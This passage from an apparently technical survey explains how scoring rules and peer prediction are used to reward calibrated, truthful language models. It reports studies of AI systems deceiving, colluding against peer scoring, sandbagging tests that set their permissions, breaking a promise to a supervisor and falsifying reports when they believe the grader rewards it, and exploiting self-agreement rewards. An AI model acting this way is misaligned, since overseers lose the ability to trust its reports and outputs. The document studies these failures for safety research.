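| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward and a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR made the model's confidence far more accurate with almost no loss of correct answers. Part of this improvement transferred to unfamiliar tasks, where ordinary training had made calibration worse. But the calibration error was still 0.21, meaning that confidence and accuracy differed by about 21 percentage points on average. The separate confidence model did nearly as well on this measure, so much of the gain comes from training on whether answers were right, regardless of which model is trained.

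A model can also have low calibration error without being able to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of about 0.235. RLCR's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, only a little better. RLCR's confidence was higher for a random correct answer than for a random wrong one about 69% of the time. After ordinary training, this figure was 50%, no better than chance.

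The result was similar for training on math problems, where RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. On other kinds of questions, it reduced the error from 0.49 to 0.25, but accuracy was 1.6 points lower. The method also worked on two other small models, though less well on Qwen3-8B, whose calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

The reward mattered more than the written analysis. Asking an ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model achieved 0.09 even without the analysis. Damani and colleagues also trained a model with half a point for "I don't know", which gives the same incentive as Kalai and colleagues' one-point penalty. When they asked this model for its confidence, the calibration error was 0.31, because training with one threshold had taught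 it only whether to answer, not how to state its confidence as a number. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends RLCR by also using confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

### Five proper rules for the same forecaster

A model forecasting a future event can't change the outcome by choosing a wrong answer, so a developer can use any strictly proper scoring rule as the whole reward. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues compared five such rules in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (August 2026). They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, on yes-or-no questions drawn from news events. For each question, the model read summaries of articles published before a cutoff date and stated a probability. One question was whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire before March 2026.

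The researchers trained on 7,076 of the 8,041 questions and tested on the other 965. Besides the log, Brier and spherical scores, they tried two rules from the beta family, in which the designer chooses how much weight each decision threshold gets. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low thresholds, and Beta(8,8) puts most weight on thresholds near one half.

| Training rule | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error |
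|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 |
| Log | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 |

Training with each of the five rules significantly improved the Brier score. A forecaster who gave every test event a probability of 28.5%, the share that actually happened, would have scored 0.204. The differences between the rules are smaller, and the researchers trained only one model with each rule for this comparison. When they repeated the training three times with the log and Brier rules, the Brier-trained models had Brier scores from 0.164 to 0.168, a range about as wide as the gap between most of the rules. The log-trained models did slightly better on average, even by the Brier score.

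The log rule's advantage in calibration held up better, with an average error of 0.043 over the three runs against 0.066 for the Brier rule. The researchers used a statistical model to separate the sources of forecasting error. The Brier-trained models' forecasts contained more information about the outcomes, while the log-trained models' had less bias and less random variation. Both differences appeared in the original comparison and in the repeated runs.

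### Why the rules teach differently

An agent that could calculate its expected score exactly would give the same forecasts under all five rules, but a language model learns from a limited number of examples, so the size of the penalty for each kind of error matters. In this experiment, the model made eight forecasts per question, and training raised the probability of those that scored above the group's average. If a rule gives two forecasts nearly the same score, the model learns little about which is better.

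If a forecaster overstates a probability by five percentage points, the Brier rule adds an average penalty of 0.0025, whether the true probability is 10% or 50%. Under the log rule, the added penalty is about twice as large at 10% as at 50%. Under Beta(8,8), it is nearly 200 times smaller at 10% than at 50%, because that rule puts almost no weight on low thresholds. Most of the events in the news questions didn't happen, so a model trained with Beta(8,8) got little guidance on many of its forecasts. This could explain why it had the worst calibration of the five models, although the result comes from only one training run.

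The shape of the penalty can also push errors in one direction. The Brier rule penalizes errors in both directions equally, but Tan and colleagues built some rewards that penalized small errors towards high confidence less than those towards low confidence, and others that penalized them more. All of these rewards were strictly proper, but the trained models tended to err in the direction that was penalized less.

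Turtel and colleagues used the same training settings for every rule, without tuning them for each one. The model trained with Beta(8,8) wrote answers about seven times as long as the one trained with the spherical score, so the runs used different amounts of computation. The experiment shows that the choice among proper rules can matter in practice, but not which rule would be best for another model or set of questions.

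### A training step that makes a proper rule improper

A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates several responses to each question and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. This preserves a proper scoring rule's guarantee, but GRPO then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can undo the guarantee.

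Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model makes two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9. If the event happens, 0.9 gets the better Brier score by 0.08. If it doesn't, 0.7 gets the better score by 0.32. On average, 0.7 is ahead by 0.3 × 0.32 − 0.7 × 0.08, or 0.04. But dividing by the standard deviation of the two scores makes the margin the same in both cases. Training then favors 0.9, which scores better 70% of the time. The algorithm therefore rewards the model for being closer to the outcome more often, which encourages exaggerated forecasts.

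*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), by Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec, traces the overconfidence of models trained with GRPO to this division and reports calibrated forecasts without it. *AlphaBet* (2026) tested the same change on a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, with both the Brier and log scores. With the division, both scores steadily worsened during training as the model's probabilities became too extreme, though it still picked the right outcome about as often. Damani, Tan and Turtel and their colleagues all left out the division.

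If the model chooses from a fixed list and the developer knows the correct option, the developer can apply the scoring rule directly to the probabilities the model gives the options, as in pretraining, without having to generate answers and reward them. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) recommends this because it has the same optimum without the noise from sampling answers. *SanSi* (2026) describes a comparison with a reward whose average effect follows the Brier score. Over three runs, accuracy was about 72% with either method, and the reward gave a slightly lower calibration error each time. Reinforcement learning is more useful when the model has to write out its reasoning and produce its own answer, as with RLCR.

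### Calibration and honesty

RLCR trains a model to state its confidence in a single answer, on questions for which the developer has an answer key. A model can do this well by recognizing the kinds of question it usually gets wrong, even if its confidence in different answers to the same question is inconsistent. On unfamiliar datasets, when Damani and colleagues had the RLCR model answer the same question several times, its total confidence in mutually exclusive answers often exceeded 100%. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the claims the model makes along the way are true, or whether its written analysis is the real reason for its confidence.

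The model's stated confidence predicts the grader's verdict, which may differ from the truth. Suppose a grader accepts a polished but false answer 80% of the time, and a correct answer with an unfamiliar argument only 60% of the time. Under RLCR, the average reward is 0.64 for the false answer and 0.36 for the correct one, so the model learns to give the false answer with 80% confidence. The model would be perfectly calibrated by the grader's standard. Damani and colleagues reduced this problem by training only on math problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly. Open-ended questions are harder to grade, and for many questions the developer has no answer key.

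## Language models scored by how well their answers predict one another

A developer without an answer key can still compare the answers of several models, as the website compared Ann's review with Ben's. But that comparison required the probability that Ben would say "good" after Ann did, and nobody has such probabilities for essays or proofs. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) obtains them from a small language model, which it calls the expert.

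Suppose Alice and Bob are language models that have answered the same question, and the developer wants to score Alice's answer:

1. The expert reads three earlier questions with both models' answers, then the new question and Alice's answer to it.
2. A program feeds Bob's actual answer through the expert and records the probability that the expert gave it.
3. The program repeats this with all of Alice's answers left out.
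4. Alice earns the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second.

Alice's score is therefore the improvement in the expert's log score. Each model plays both roles with every other model, and its scores are added up. The design also includes a log-score reward to encourage the expert to predict honestly, but the experiments didn't use it.

If a question has two equally likely answers and each model is independently right 80% of the time, a good expert gives Bob's answer a probability of 0.5 before seeing Alice's. After seeing hers, it gives his answer 0.68 if the two match and 0.32 if they don't. Alice scores ln(0.68/0.5), or 0.31, for a match and ln(0.32/0.5), or −0.45, otherwise. On average, she scores 0.066 if she answers honestly and −0.205 if she lies. If she always says "yes", an expert that has noticed this ignores her answer, and she scores zero.

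### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior over everyone's answers, though the developer need not know it. Each participant has a private answer, which it either reports or alters by some rule. It is then an equilibrium for everyone, including the experts, to be honest, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected payoff. If Alice alone alters her answers, the expert treats them as honest and predicts Bob's less well. If the whole group settles on another equilibrium, the expert accounts for the alterations, and Alice's average payoff is the mutual information between the altered answers, which can't exceed the mutual information between the original ones.

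The theorem compares what Alice earns by being honest with what she would earn otherwise, and does not guarantee that she will outscore a less knowledgeable Bob. If the expert's probabilities all came from one consistent joint distribution, Alice's answer would improve the prediction of Bob's by exactly as much as his improved the prediction of hers, so the two would earn the same on every question, even if Bob were lying. Qiu and colleagues argue that a model that solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while the reverse is harder. With only two participants, this asymmetry can affect the ranking only because real experts are inconsistent. Contests between two models therefore test how small language models behave, not whether the theorem is true.

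The second theorem drops the shared prior. It assumes that participants and experts draw their priors from the same population, and it puts limits on two quantities. I₀ limits how strongly one participant's answer can bear on another's, and L₀ limits how far two agents' probabilities for the same answer can differ, both on a logarithmic scale. With probability 1 − δ, no agent can then gain more than ε by departing from honesty, provided that the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

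(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) · ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

where |A| is the number of possible answers. Suppose a question has four options, and every agent always gives each option a probability of at least 1%. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 7,500 participants and 7,500 experts. Smaller groups may work too, but the theorem doesn't cover them, and the training experiment used four participants and one expert. For answers hundreds of words long, two models' log-probabilities can differ far more than they do for four options, so the required numbers would be larger still.

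### Retraining a deceptive model

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 subject areas and rewrote them to call for free-form answers. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to restore its accuracy without using the correct answers. Four copies of Llama answered the questions, one of them instructed to deceive, and SmolLM-135M, a model about one sixtieth the size, served as the expert. The researchers paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and trained the fine-tuned model on 120,000 pairs to prefer the higher-scoring answer.

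This training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than asking a model to judge the answers directly, whether the judge was the same tiny model or Mistral-7B, which is about fifty times larger. It had little effect on a Llama model that had not learned to deceive.

The conditions were favorable, since three of the four copies were honest. The researchers also ranked all the pairs before training, so the model could not search for false answers that the expert would score highly. The experiment therefore applied little optimization pressure, although Qiu and colleagues conclude that peer prediction is robust against it.

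### Weak experts and strong liars

The researchers compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model, using experts with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. Direct judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. The peer score still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert, and it generally separated honest from deceptive answers better as the size gap grew.

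Their explanation is that a strong expert can work out Bob's answer by itself, so Alice's answer adds little. A weak expert depends on Alice's answer, so a false one does more harm to its prediction. The trend also appeared with MisleadLM, a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people.

The advantage of a weak expert varied. With two copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a 360-million-parameter expert scored the honest copy higher on 80% of questions. With two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen expert did so on only 44%. But the 7-billion-parameter Qwen expert did so on 81% with copies of a model less than a quarter its size.

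*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) also found that scores based on mutual information withstand manipulation better than judges do. After the answers were adversarially rewritten, its score separated faithful answers from problematic ones with an AUC above 0.70 (chance is 0.5), while the judges' AUC fell to between 0.54 and 0.67.

### When half the group deceives

Qiu and colleagues' theorems protect against a model that deceives alone, but not against collusion. The researchers tested this limit by telling one, two or three of four Llama copies to deceive. With Mistral-7B as the expert, a lone deceiver scored below the honest copies, but when two or more deceived, deception scored higher than honesty. This happened even though the deceivers shared only an instruction and had not agreed on anything.

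A 360-million-parameter expert did better, still favoring the honest copies when two of the four were deceptive, though the results were mixed with three. In every case, a copy would on average have scored higher by being honest than by deceiving if the others' answers stayed the same. The theorem concerns this comparison, but a developer who ranks answers for training relies on comparing different models' scores.

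Using a small expert may therefore help, but each expert was tested in only one setup. The threat is also greater than it would be with four separate volunteers. Training a model changes all its copies together, so a whole group could become deceptive at once, and agents that are meant to be isolated may find ways to communicate.

### Scores that reward wrong answers

A separate test, with three Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B as participants, measured the correlation between an answer's score and whether the answer was correct. The table shows the results.

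| Size of expert or judge | 135M | 360M | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer score | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Direct judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low even for a useful score. But that can't explain the negative correlation with the 7B expert, where wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. The best result in the table comes from the largest judge.

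A good expert could produce this result without violating the theorem. Suppose the expert knows the correct answer to a yes-or-no question and expects Bob to get it right 90% of the time. If Alice is right, the expert raises this to 92%; if she is wrong, the expert lowers it to 72%, because the question evidently confuses models. If these percentages are accurate, Alice scores 0.002 on average for a right answer and 0.128 for a wrong one. Her score depends on how much new information her answer gives the expert, and a correct answer gives almost none to an expert who already knows it. She still can't gain by lying, because deliberately giving the wrong answer when she knows the right one would score −0.12 on average.

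The correlation between models' average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject. Qiu and colleagues treated each model in each subject area as one observation and found correlations of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Across all science and mathematics subjects, the correlation was 0.66, compared with 0.33 in other subjects. They suspect this is because models' priors differ less in the sciences. The general-knowledge figure may rest on only a few observations, but it gives developers no reason to trust the score there.

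### Truth or shared mistakes

Shared mistakes can earn a high score, as grading essays by length did, if the expert couldn't have predicted them anyway. If two models answer yes-or-no questions from the same false belief, so that they always agree and say "yes" half the time, each earns ln 2, or about 0.69, per question, about ten times what the two independent models with 80% accuracy earned.

Models with similar training data make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of test results and 60% in another, about double the baseline rate or more. More accurate models made more similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question on a Colombian law test picked the same wrong option 87%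 of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right.

Even models from different companies make correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, while the figure for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude models also share some of their confident errors, though the evidence is weak because it covers only 46 questions.

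Qiu and colleagues checked whether their score merely measured similarity to an honest majority. They used honest and deceptive versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma in equal numbers, and small experts again did better than large ones. This makes the simplest version of the objection less likely. But a model told to lie differs from one that sincerely repeats a common misconception, which counts as honest in the theorem.

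A developer could try the remedy that Zhang and colleagues proposed for crowd workers and reward only what the answers share beyond the output of another model. This works if the other model makes the same mistakes but lacks the knowledge the developer wants to reward. However, models trained on similar data are likely to share both the mistakes and the knowledge.

*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) replaces the peers with repeated runs of one model. To score an answer, the program reruns the model on the same question. If the second answer doesn't match the first, the score is −1. If it does, the program runs the model on other randomly chosen questions until an answer matches the first, and the score is the number of those runs minus 1. The average score measures how much the model's answers depend on the question. Agreement between peers understates that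 dependence. When a model is right 80% of the time, its answer carries 0.193 units of information about the truth, but only 0.066 about another such model's answer. However, a model that reliably gives a different wrong answer to every question would score very well.

A similar idea can supply labels for training. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) has a model search for a set of labels where each label is easy to predict from the others. Giving every example the same label would satisfy this, so the method also requires the labels to be logically consistent.

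### Three judges and a determinant

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used peer prediction without changing any model's weights. One model answers questions, and three others, the discriminators, judge whether each answer is correct. Each discriminator is scored with Kong's determinant payment, calculated over eight questions, and an algorithm shifts its probabilities towards the verdicts that score higher. After ten rounds, the discriminators' majority verdict is final.

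The majority reached 87.0% accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and 70.7% on MMLU, while the best of four other methods reached 78.0% on ARC-Challenge and 60.0% on MMLU. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 18.1% to 22.5%, still below the 25% expected from guessing among its four options.

Kong's payment gives a discriminator a reason to report its own judgment, whether or not that judgment is right. Chen and colleagues prove that the discriminators converge on honesty, but the proof relies on Kong's assumptions and also requires the discriminators to stay close to a truthful starting point, because reversing every verdict would earn the same payment.

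They also assume that the discriminators' errors are independent once the truth is given, because the models run separately. But models that run separately can still share mistakes learned from the same data, and two of the three discriminators come from the Qwen family, as does the model they judge. On MMLU, the discriminators started at 63%, 46% and 42% and finished between 68% and 69%, so they had at least become more alike. None of the four other methods rewarded the discriminators simply for agreeing with one another, so the experiment doesn't show how much the determinant contributed.

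### Training on a group's last answer

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prediction score to adjust how strongly models learn from their own answers. Three models answer a math problem in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the reference. The method measures how much each earlier model's answer raises the probability that model gives to the reference. If the logarithm of this probability rises by r, the model trains on its own answer with weight 1/(1 + e^(r/3)). An answer that leaves the probability unchanged (r = 0) gets a weight of 0.5, while one with r = 3 gets 0.27.

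Feng and colleagues describe this as correcting the less helpful answers more strongly. But under the formula as written, training makes a model more likely to repeat its own answer, so the least helpful answers get the most reinforcement, which is close to the reverse of a peer-prediction payment. Each model sees the earlier answers and goes last in some rounds, so it may still learn from the others.

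The method raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of math problems, without using the correct answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 21.4% to 25.5% on SimulEq, a set of simultaneous-equation problems, whereas training on majority-vote answers lowered it to 20.2%. The researchers tested the models on the same problems used in training, and the gains mostly leveled off within five rounds.

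Feng and colleagues' theorem doesn't explain these results well. It represents each model's ability and the quality of the reference as numbers between 0 and 1, allows the reference to start above every model, and assumes that the reference keeps improving as long as at least one model has some ability. Under these assumptions every model ends up perfect, but on SimulEq the models finished at 15%, 15% and 26%. A majority vote of the untrained models was also less accurate than Qwen alone on all three sets, so a group's answer isn't always better than its best member's.

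### Any outcome, in theory

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, ask the broader question of how a designer can get AI agents to act as it wishes without knowing what they prefer or what they can do. An agent can hide an ability, but it can't demonstrate one it lacks. In one of their examples, an agent may deliberately underperform on tests that determine its permissions. If more capable agents are also better aligned, the designer can do as well as if it knew each agent's abilities and preferences. If more capable agents are worse aligned, testing is useless, and the designer should give every agent the same permissions.

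With two or more agents, the designer can check one agent's report against another's. An agent's type consists of its abilities, its preferences and its beliefs, including its beliefs about the other agents. Each agent reports its type, and the designer tells it what to do. If it obeys, it receives

Λ(2β(r) − Σβ²) − u

β lists the probabilities that an agent of the reported type would give to the other agents' possible types, and β(r) is the probability it would give to the types they reported. The part in brackets is a Brier score with a constant added, and Λ is a multiplier the designer chooses. The last term, u, is the satisfaction the reported type would get from the outcome, and subtracting it cancels the agent's own preferences. An agent that disobeys receives a reward of minus infinity.

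A false report lowers the expected score by Λ times the squared distance between the two types' beliefs. The agent may also gain from a false report, because the designer then cancels the wrong preferences, but this gain is bounded. If no two types have the same beliefs, a large enough Λ makes the loss exceed the gain. The designer can therefore make honesty and obedience an equilibrium for any rule that asks agents only for actions they can take. A company couldn't afford to pay employees this way, but Bergemann and colleagues point out that a reward in training is just a number, so increasing it need not cost money.

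In their worked example, the state of the world is equally likely to be good or bad. In the good state, two agents both have type H. In the bad state, one of them, picked at random, has type L. The designer wants both to act if the state is good and neither to act if it is bad, but each agent always prefers to act. An agent of type H gives the other a two-thirds chance of being H, while an agent of type L is certain that the other is H. Before multiplication by Λ, the scores are:

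| | Other reports H | Other reports L |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Agent reports L | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent of type H expects 5/9 from telling the truth and 1/3 from lying. An agent of type L expects 1 from telling the truth and 7/9 from lying. Both types therefore report honestly, and the designer learns the state and gets the right actions every time.

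Bergemann and colleagues call the result a benchmark, in the spirit of a 1988 theorem by Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean, which shows that a seller can use the correlation between bidders' private information to capture the whole gain from an auction. Both results depend on exact knowledge of beliefs. The designer must already know what every type believes, whereas in Qiu and colleagues' method the expert estimates how one answer bears on another. If a deceptive agent and an honest one have the same beliefs about their peers, the designer can't use the score to tell them apart. If one gives a peer's type a probability of 0.70 and the other 0.69, the designer may need a Λ of 5,000 to outweigh a gain of 1 from lying. An error of less than one percentage point in estimating those beliefs could then make lying the better choice. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that such problems may motivate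 mechanisms that depend less on the fine details of beliefs.

The agents must also care about the reward, and care more as it grows. A training algorithm such as GRPO would cancel the multiplier because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. Honesty is also not the only equilibrium. In the example, one agent could always report H and the other always L. Neither would gain by changing its report alone, and they would not act in any state of the world.

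## Learning algorithms in a peer-prediction game

No agent gains by deviating from an equilibrium on its own, but the agents still have to reach it. Each training update makes a language model a little more likely to give responses that scored well, and the model doesn't work out what its peers will report. In *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) asked whether two learners that adjust to past rewards would end up reporting honestly.

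Suppose Ann and Ben review the same series of products. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, the simplest case of correlated agreement, Ann earns 1 if her rating of a product matches Ben's rating of it and loses 1 if hers matches his rating of the previous product. Ann can report her impression honestly, report the opposite, always say "good" or always say "bad".

### Learners without regret

Ann's regret is the most she could have earned by using one of these four strategies in every round, with Ben's ratings unchanged, minus what she actually earned. If honesty would have earned her 18 points over 100 rounds and she earned 10, her regret is at least 8 points. An algorithm has no regret if its average regret per round falls to zero or below as the rounds go on. Many standard learning algorithms have this property, and Chen and colleagues proved that the models in their peer elicitation game do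 too.

No-regret learners can still be dishonest. Suppose Ann and Ben agree to give the same ratings, alternating between "good" and "bad", without trying the products. Each reviewer's rating always matches the other's rating of the same product and never the other's rating of the previous one, so each earns 1 per round, compared with 0.18 for honest reviewers. If Ann had used any one of the four strategies throughout while Ben kept alternating, she would have averaged zero, so her regret is well below zero. Feng, Yu and Chen proved that every payment rule that uses ratings from a fixed number of past rounds allows some collusive sequence of this kind. Earlier theorems excluded such sequences by assuming that each reviewer treats all products the same way.

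### Learners that follow their past rewards

The positive theorem assumes that the agents learn in a certain way. Each learner keeps a running total of what each strategy would have earned so far, and chooses its next strategy at random, with probabilities that depend only on these totals. Apart from their totals, it must treat the strategies alike, and it must never favor one with a lower total. As one strategy's lead grows, the probability of choosing any other must shrink towards zero quickly enough. Multiplicative weights, a common algorithm, meets these conditions. In one version, the learner chooses each strategy with probability proportional to e raised to its total, so once a strategy leads by 10 points, the learner chooses another less than once in 7,000 rounds.

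The requirement about speed corrects a problem that Sergey Alexeev found in the 2022 version of the proof. Without this requirement, the probability of choosing the leading strategy still tends to one, but the learners might go on occasionally choosing other strategies forever.

Under these conditions, Ann and Ben are certain to end up either both honest or both reversing every rating. Always saying "good" can't build a lead, because it loses whatever it gained from Ben switching to "good" when he switches back. The totals for honesty and reversal always add up to zero, so at any point at least one of them is not behind, and a learner chooses that one at least a quarter of the time. If Ann is mostly honest while Ben mostly reverses, both lose points until one of them changes. Eventually, the same strategy gains a large lead for both of them by chance, and from then on each one's choice raises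 the other's reward for matching it.

When good and bad products are equally common, learners that start with no history are as likely to reverse every rating as to report honestly. A language model has already learned the ordinary meanings of "good" and "bad", which should make a reversal much less likely.

The theorem covers only questions with two answers and assumes that honest reporting takes no effort. It also requires each kind of agreement to be more common than either kind of disagreement. If nine products in ten are good, two honest reviewers both say "bad" 10% of the time, but Ann says "bad" and Ben "good" 16% of the time, so the theorem doesn't apply. The learners also have to know what their unused strategies would have earned, whereas reinforcement learning usually scores only the responses a model gave.

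Feng, Yu and Chen also ran simulations, but these don't test the theorem. The simulated impressions don't meet the correlation requirement, and runs in which both learners settled on the same constant answer also count as converged.

### How many honest players it takes

Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes (2016), in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, studied a large population instead of a pair. In replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology, the share of the population using a strategy grows when that strategy earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. If x is the share, U the strategy's payoff and A the average payoff, the share grows at the rate x(U − A).

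Suppose a website gives reviewers 1 point for matching ratings, and a share h of reviewers is honest while the rest always say "good". An honest reviewer earns 0.68h + 0.5(1 − h) on average, and one who always says "good" earns 0.5h + (1 − h). Honesty earns more only if h is above about 74%, so a population that starts at 70% honest ends up always saying "good". The original peer-prediction method with the Brier score has the same threshold. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, honest reviewers earn 0.18h and the others earn nothing, so honesty spreads from any starting share. But if trying a product takes effort worth 0.05 points, honesty spreads only if more than about 28% of reviewers start out honest.

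Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes fitted models to 104 peer-grading questions from online courses. For each question and payment rule, they started from 100 random mixes of strategies and counted how many led to everyone reporting honestly. Correlated agreement did best among the rules that suit a course with few graders per assignment. Plain agreement and the original method did much worse. Results for the direct extension of the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule to more than two grades varied widely, because students could gain by treating similar grades as one.

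They also simulated a payment rule designed so that unanimous answers are not an equilibrium, but the population still drifted until nearly everyone gave the same answer. The simulations make correlated agreement look somewhat better than it is, because they left out reversal and slightly penalized dishonest strategies that still depend on what the grader saw. That penalty broke the tie between honesty and merging grades.

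### Does training find what the reward makes optimal?

Equilibrium analysis is a useful guide to AI training if training moves a model towards the behavior that earns the most reward. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from Gary Becker's 1968 economic model of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offense against the risk of punishment. In the paper's version, a solver model answers questions and an auditor model decides which answers to check. Both models are trained with rewards.

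Unlike the teacher who regrades essays, the auditor needs a reason to check. If it earns 1 for catching a bad answer and loses 0.1 for each check, checking is worthwhile only when more than 10% of answers are bad. If the solver gains 1 from a bad answer and loses 10 when caught, it does better by giving good answers only when the auditor checks more than 10% of answers. In the only equilibrium, therefore, 10% of answers are bad and the auditor checks 10% of all answers. Doubling the solver's penalty halves the share of answers checked but doesn't change the share that are bad.

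Agarwal and colleagues note that training won't generally settle at this equilibrium. When the solver improves, the auditor learns to stop checking, and the solver can then relapse. They therefore let a program switch among eight sets of rewards during training, favoring those that had recently worked well. They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model that could either write code or decline. Wrong solutions fell from 61.9% of all responses to 28.6%, but stayed near 60% under either of two fixed sets of rewards. On a separate set of programming problems, the adaptively trained model again gave far fewer wrong solutions, but it declined more often and solved fewer problems than a model trained with a fixed right-or-wrong reward. Each method had only one training run. The comparison favors changing the rewards, but it doesn't show whether the models under fixed rewards were circling the equilibrium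 or had simply learned little.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and habits produced it, and that an agent trained this way need not come to want reward. If a trainer presses a reward button when a robot puts trash in a bin, the robot's habits of recognizing and picking up trash grow stronger, but nothing in that process requires the robot to care about the button. Theorems that guarantee optimal results typically assume that the agent tries every action, which real agents don't. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about the essay, includes the writer Gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

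Training can reward one goal and produce another. In a well-known example, a video-game agent earned reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. Running right and looking for the coin therefore earned the same reward, and the agent learned to run right.

The two sides agree about a single training step. Agarwal and colleagues say they use "incentive" only to mean that training makes a behavior locally more likely. The two sides disagree about where many such steps lead, and earlier experiments partly support each side. Models trained with an unsafe confidence reward learned that answering "Unknown" with zero confidence got the highest reward, but a larger model trained with a similar reward did not. Training with different strictly proper rules also produced different forecasters, even though the rules had the same optimum.

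### A test for pursuing reward

A model that pursues reward and a model with good habits can behave identically as long as the reward favors good behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believes about its grader, the program that scores it. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

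The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports the same pattern in a test about falsifying regulatory reports.

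This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behavior depend on what it thinks earns reward. Turner expected reward to be at most a secondary motive, but acknowledged not having analyzed models that begin with pretraining. Pretraining includes text about rewards and graders, so later training can strengthen a model's habit of thinking about them. The experiment doesn't show whether the late model pursued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

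### Which equilibrium training reaches

A common way to train a model without an answer key is to sample several of its answers and reward those that match the most common one, which amounts to rewarding copies of the model simply for agreeing. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this training drives the model towards its initially most likely answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

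When two answers start close together, chance helps determine which one wins. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *The Race Is Decided Early!* that the first few rounds of samples largely decide the winner. In one of their simulations, the answer that started second won 30% of the time. They also trained three language models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions later changed its answer. Before training, they made predictions from each model's starting state, and these were better than those of a statistical model fitted to the results.

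Long training on such rewards can also make a model worse. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that models can learn to exploit rewards based on their own answers, after which their performance collapses. One way to exploit plain agreement is to give the same answer to every question, as many of the candy-game players did. Correlated agreement would not reward this, but it would still reward a model for settling on a different answer to each question, whether or not those answers were right.

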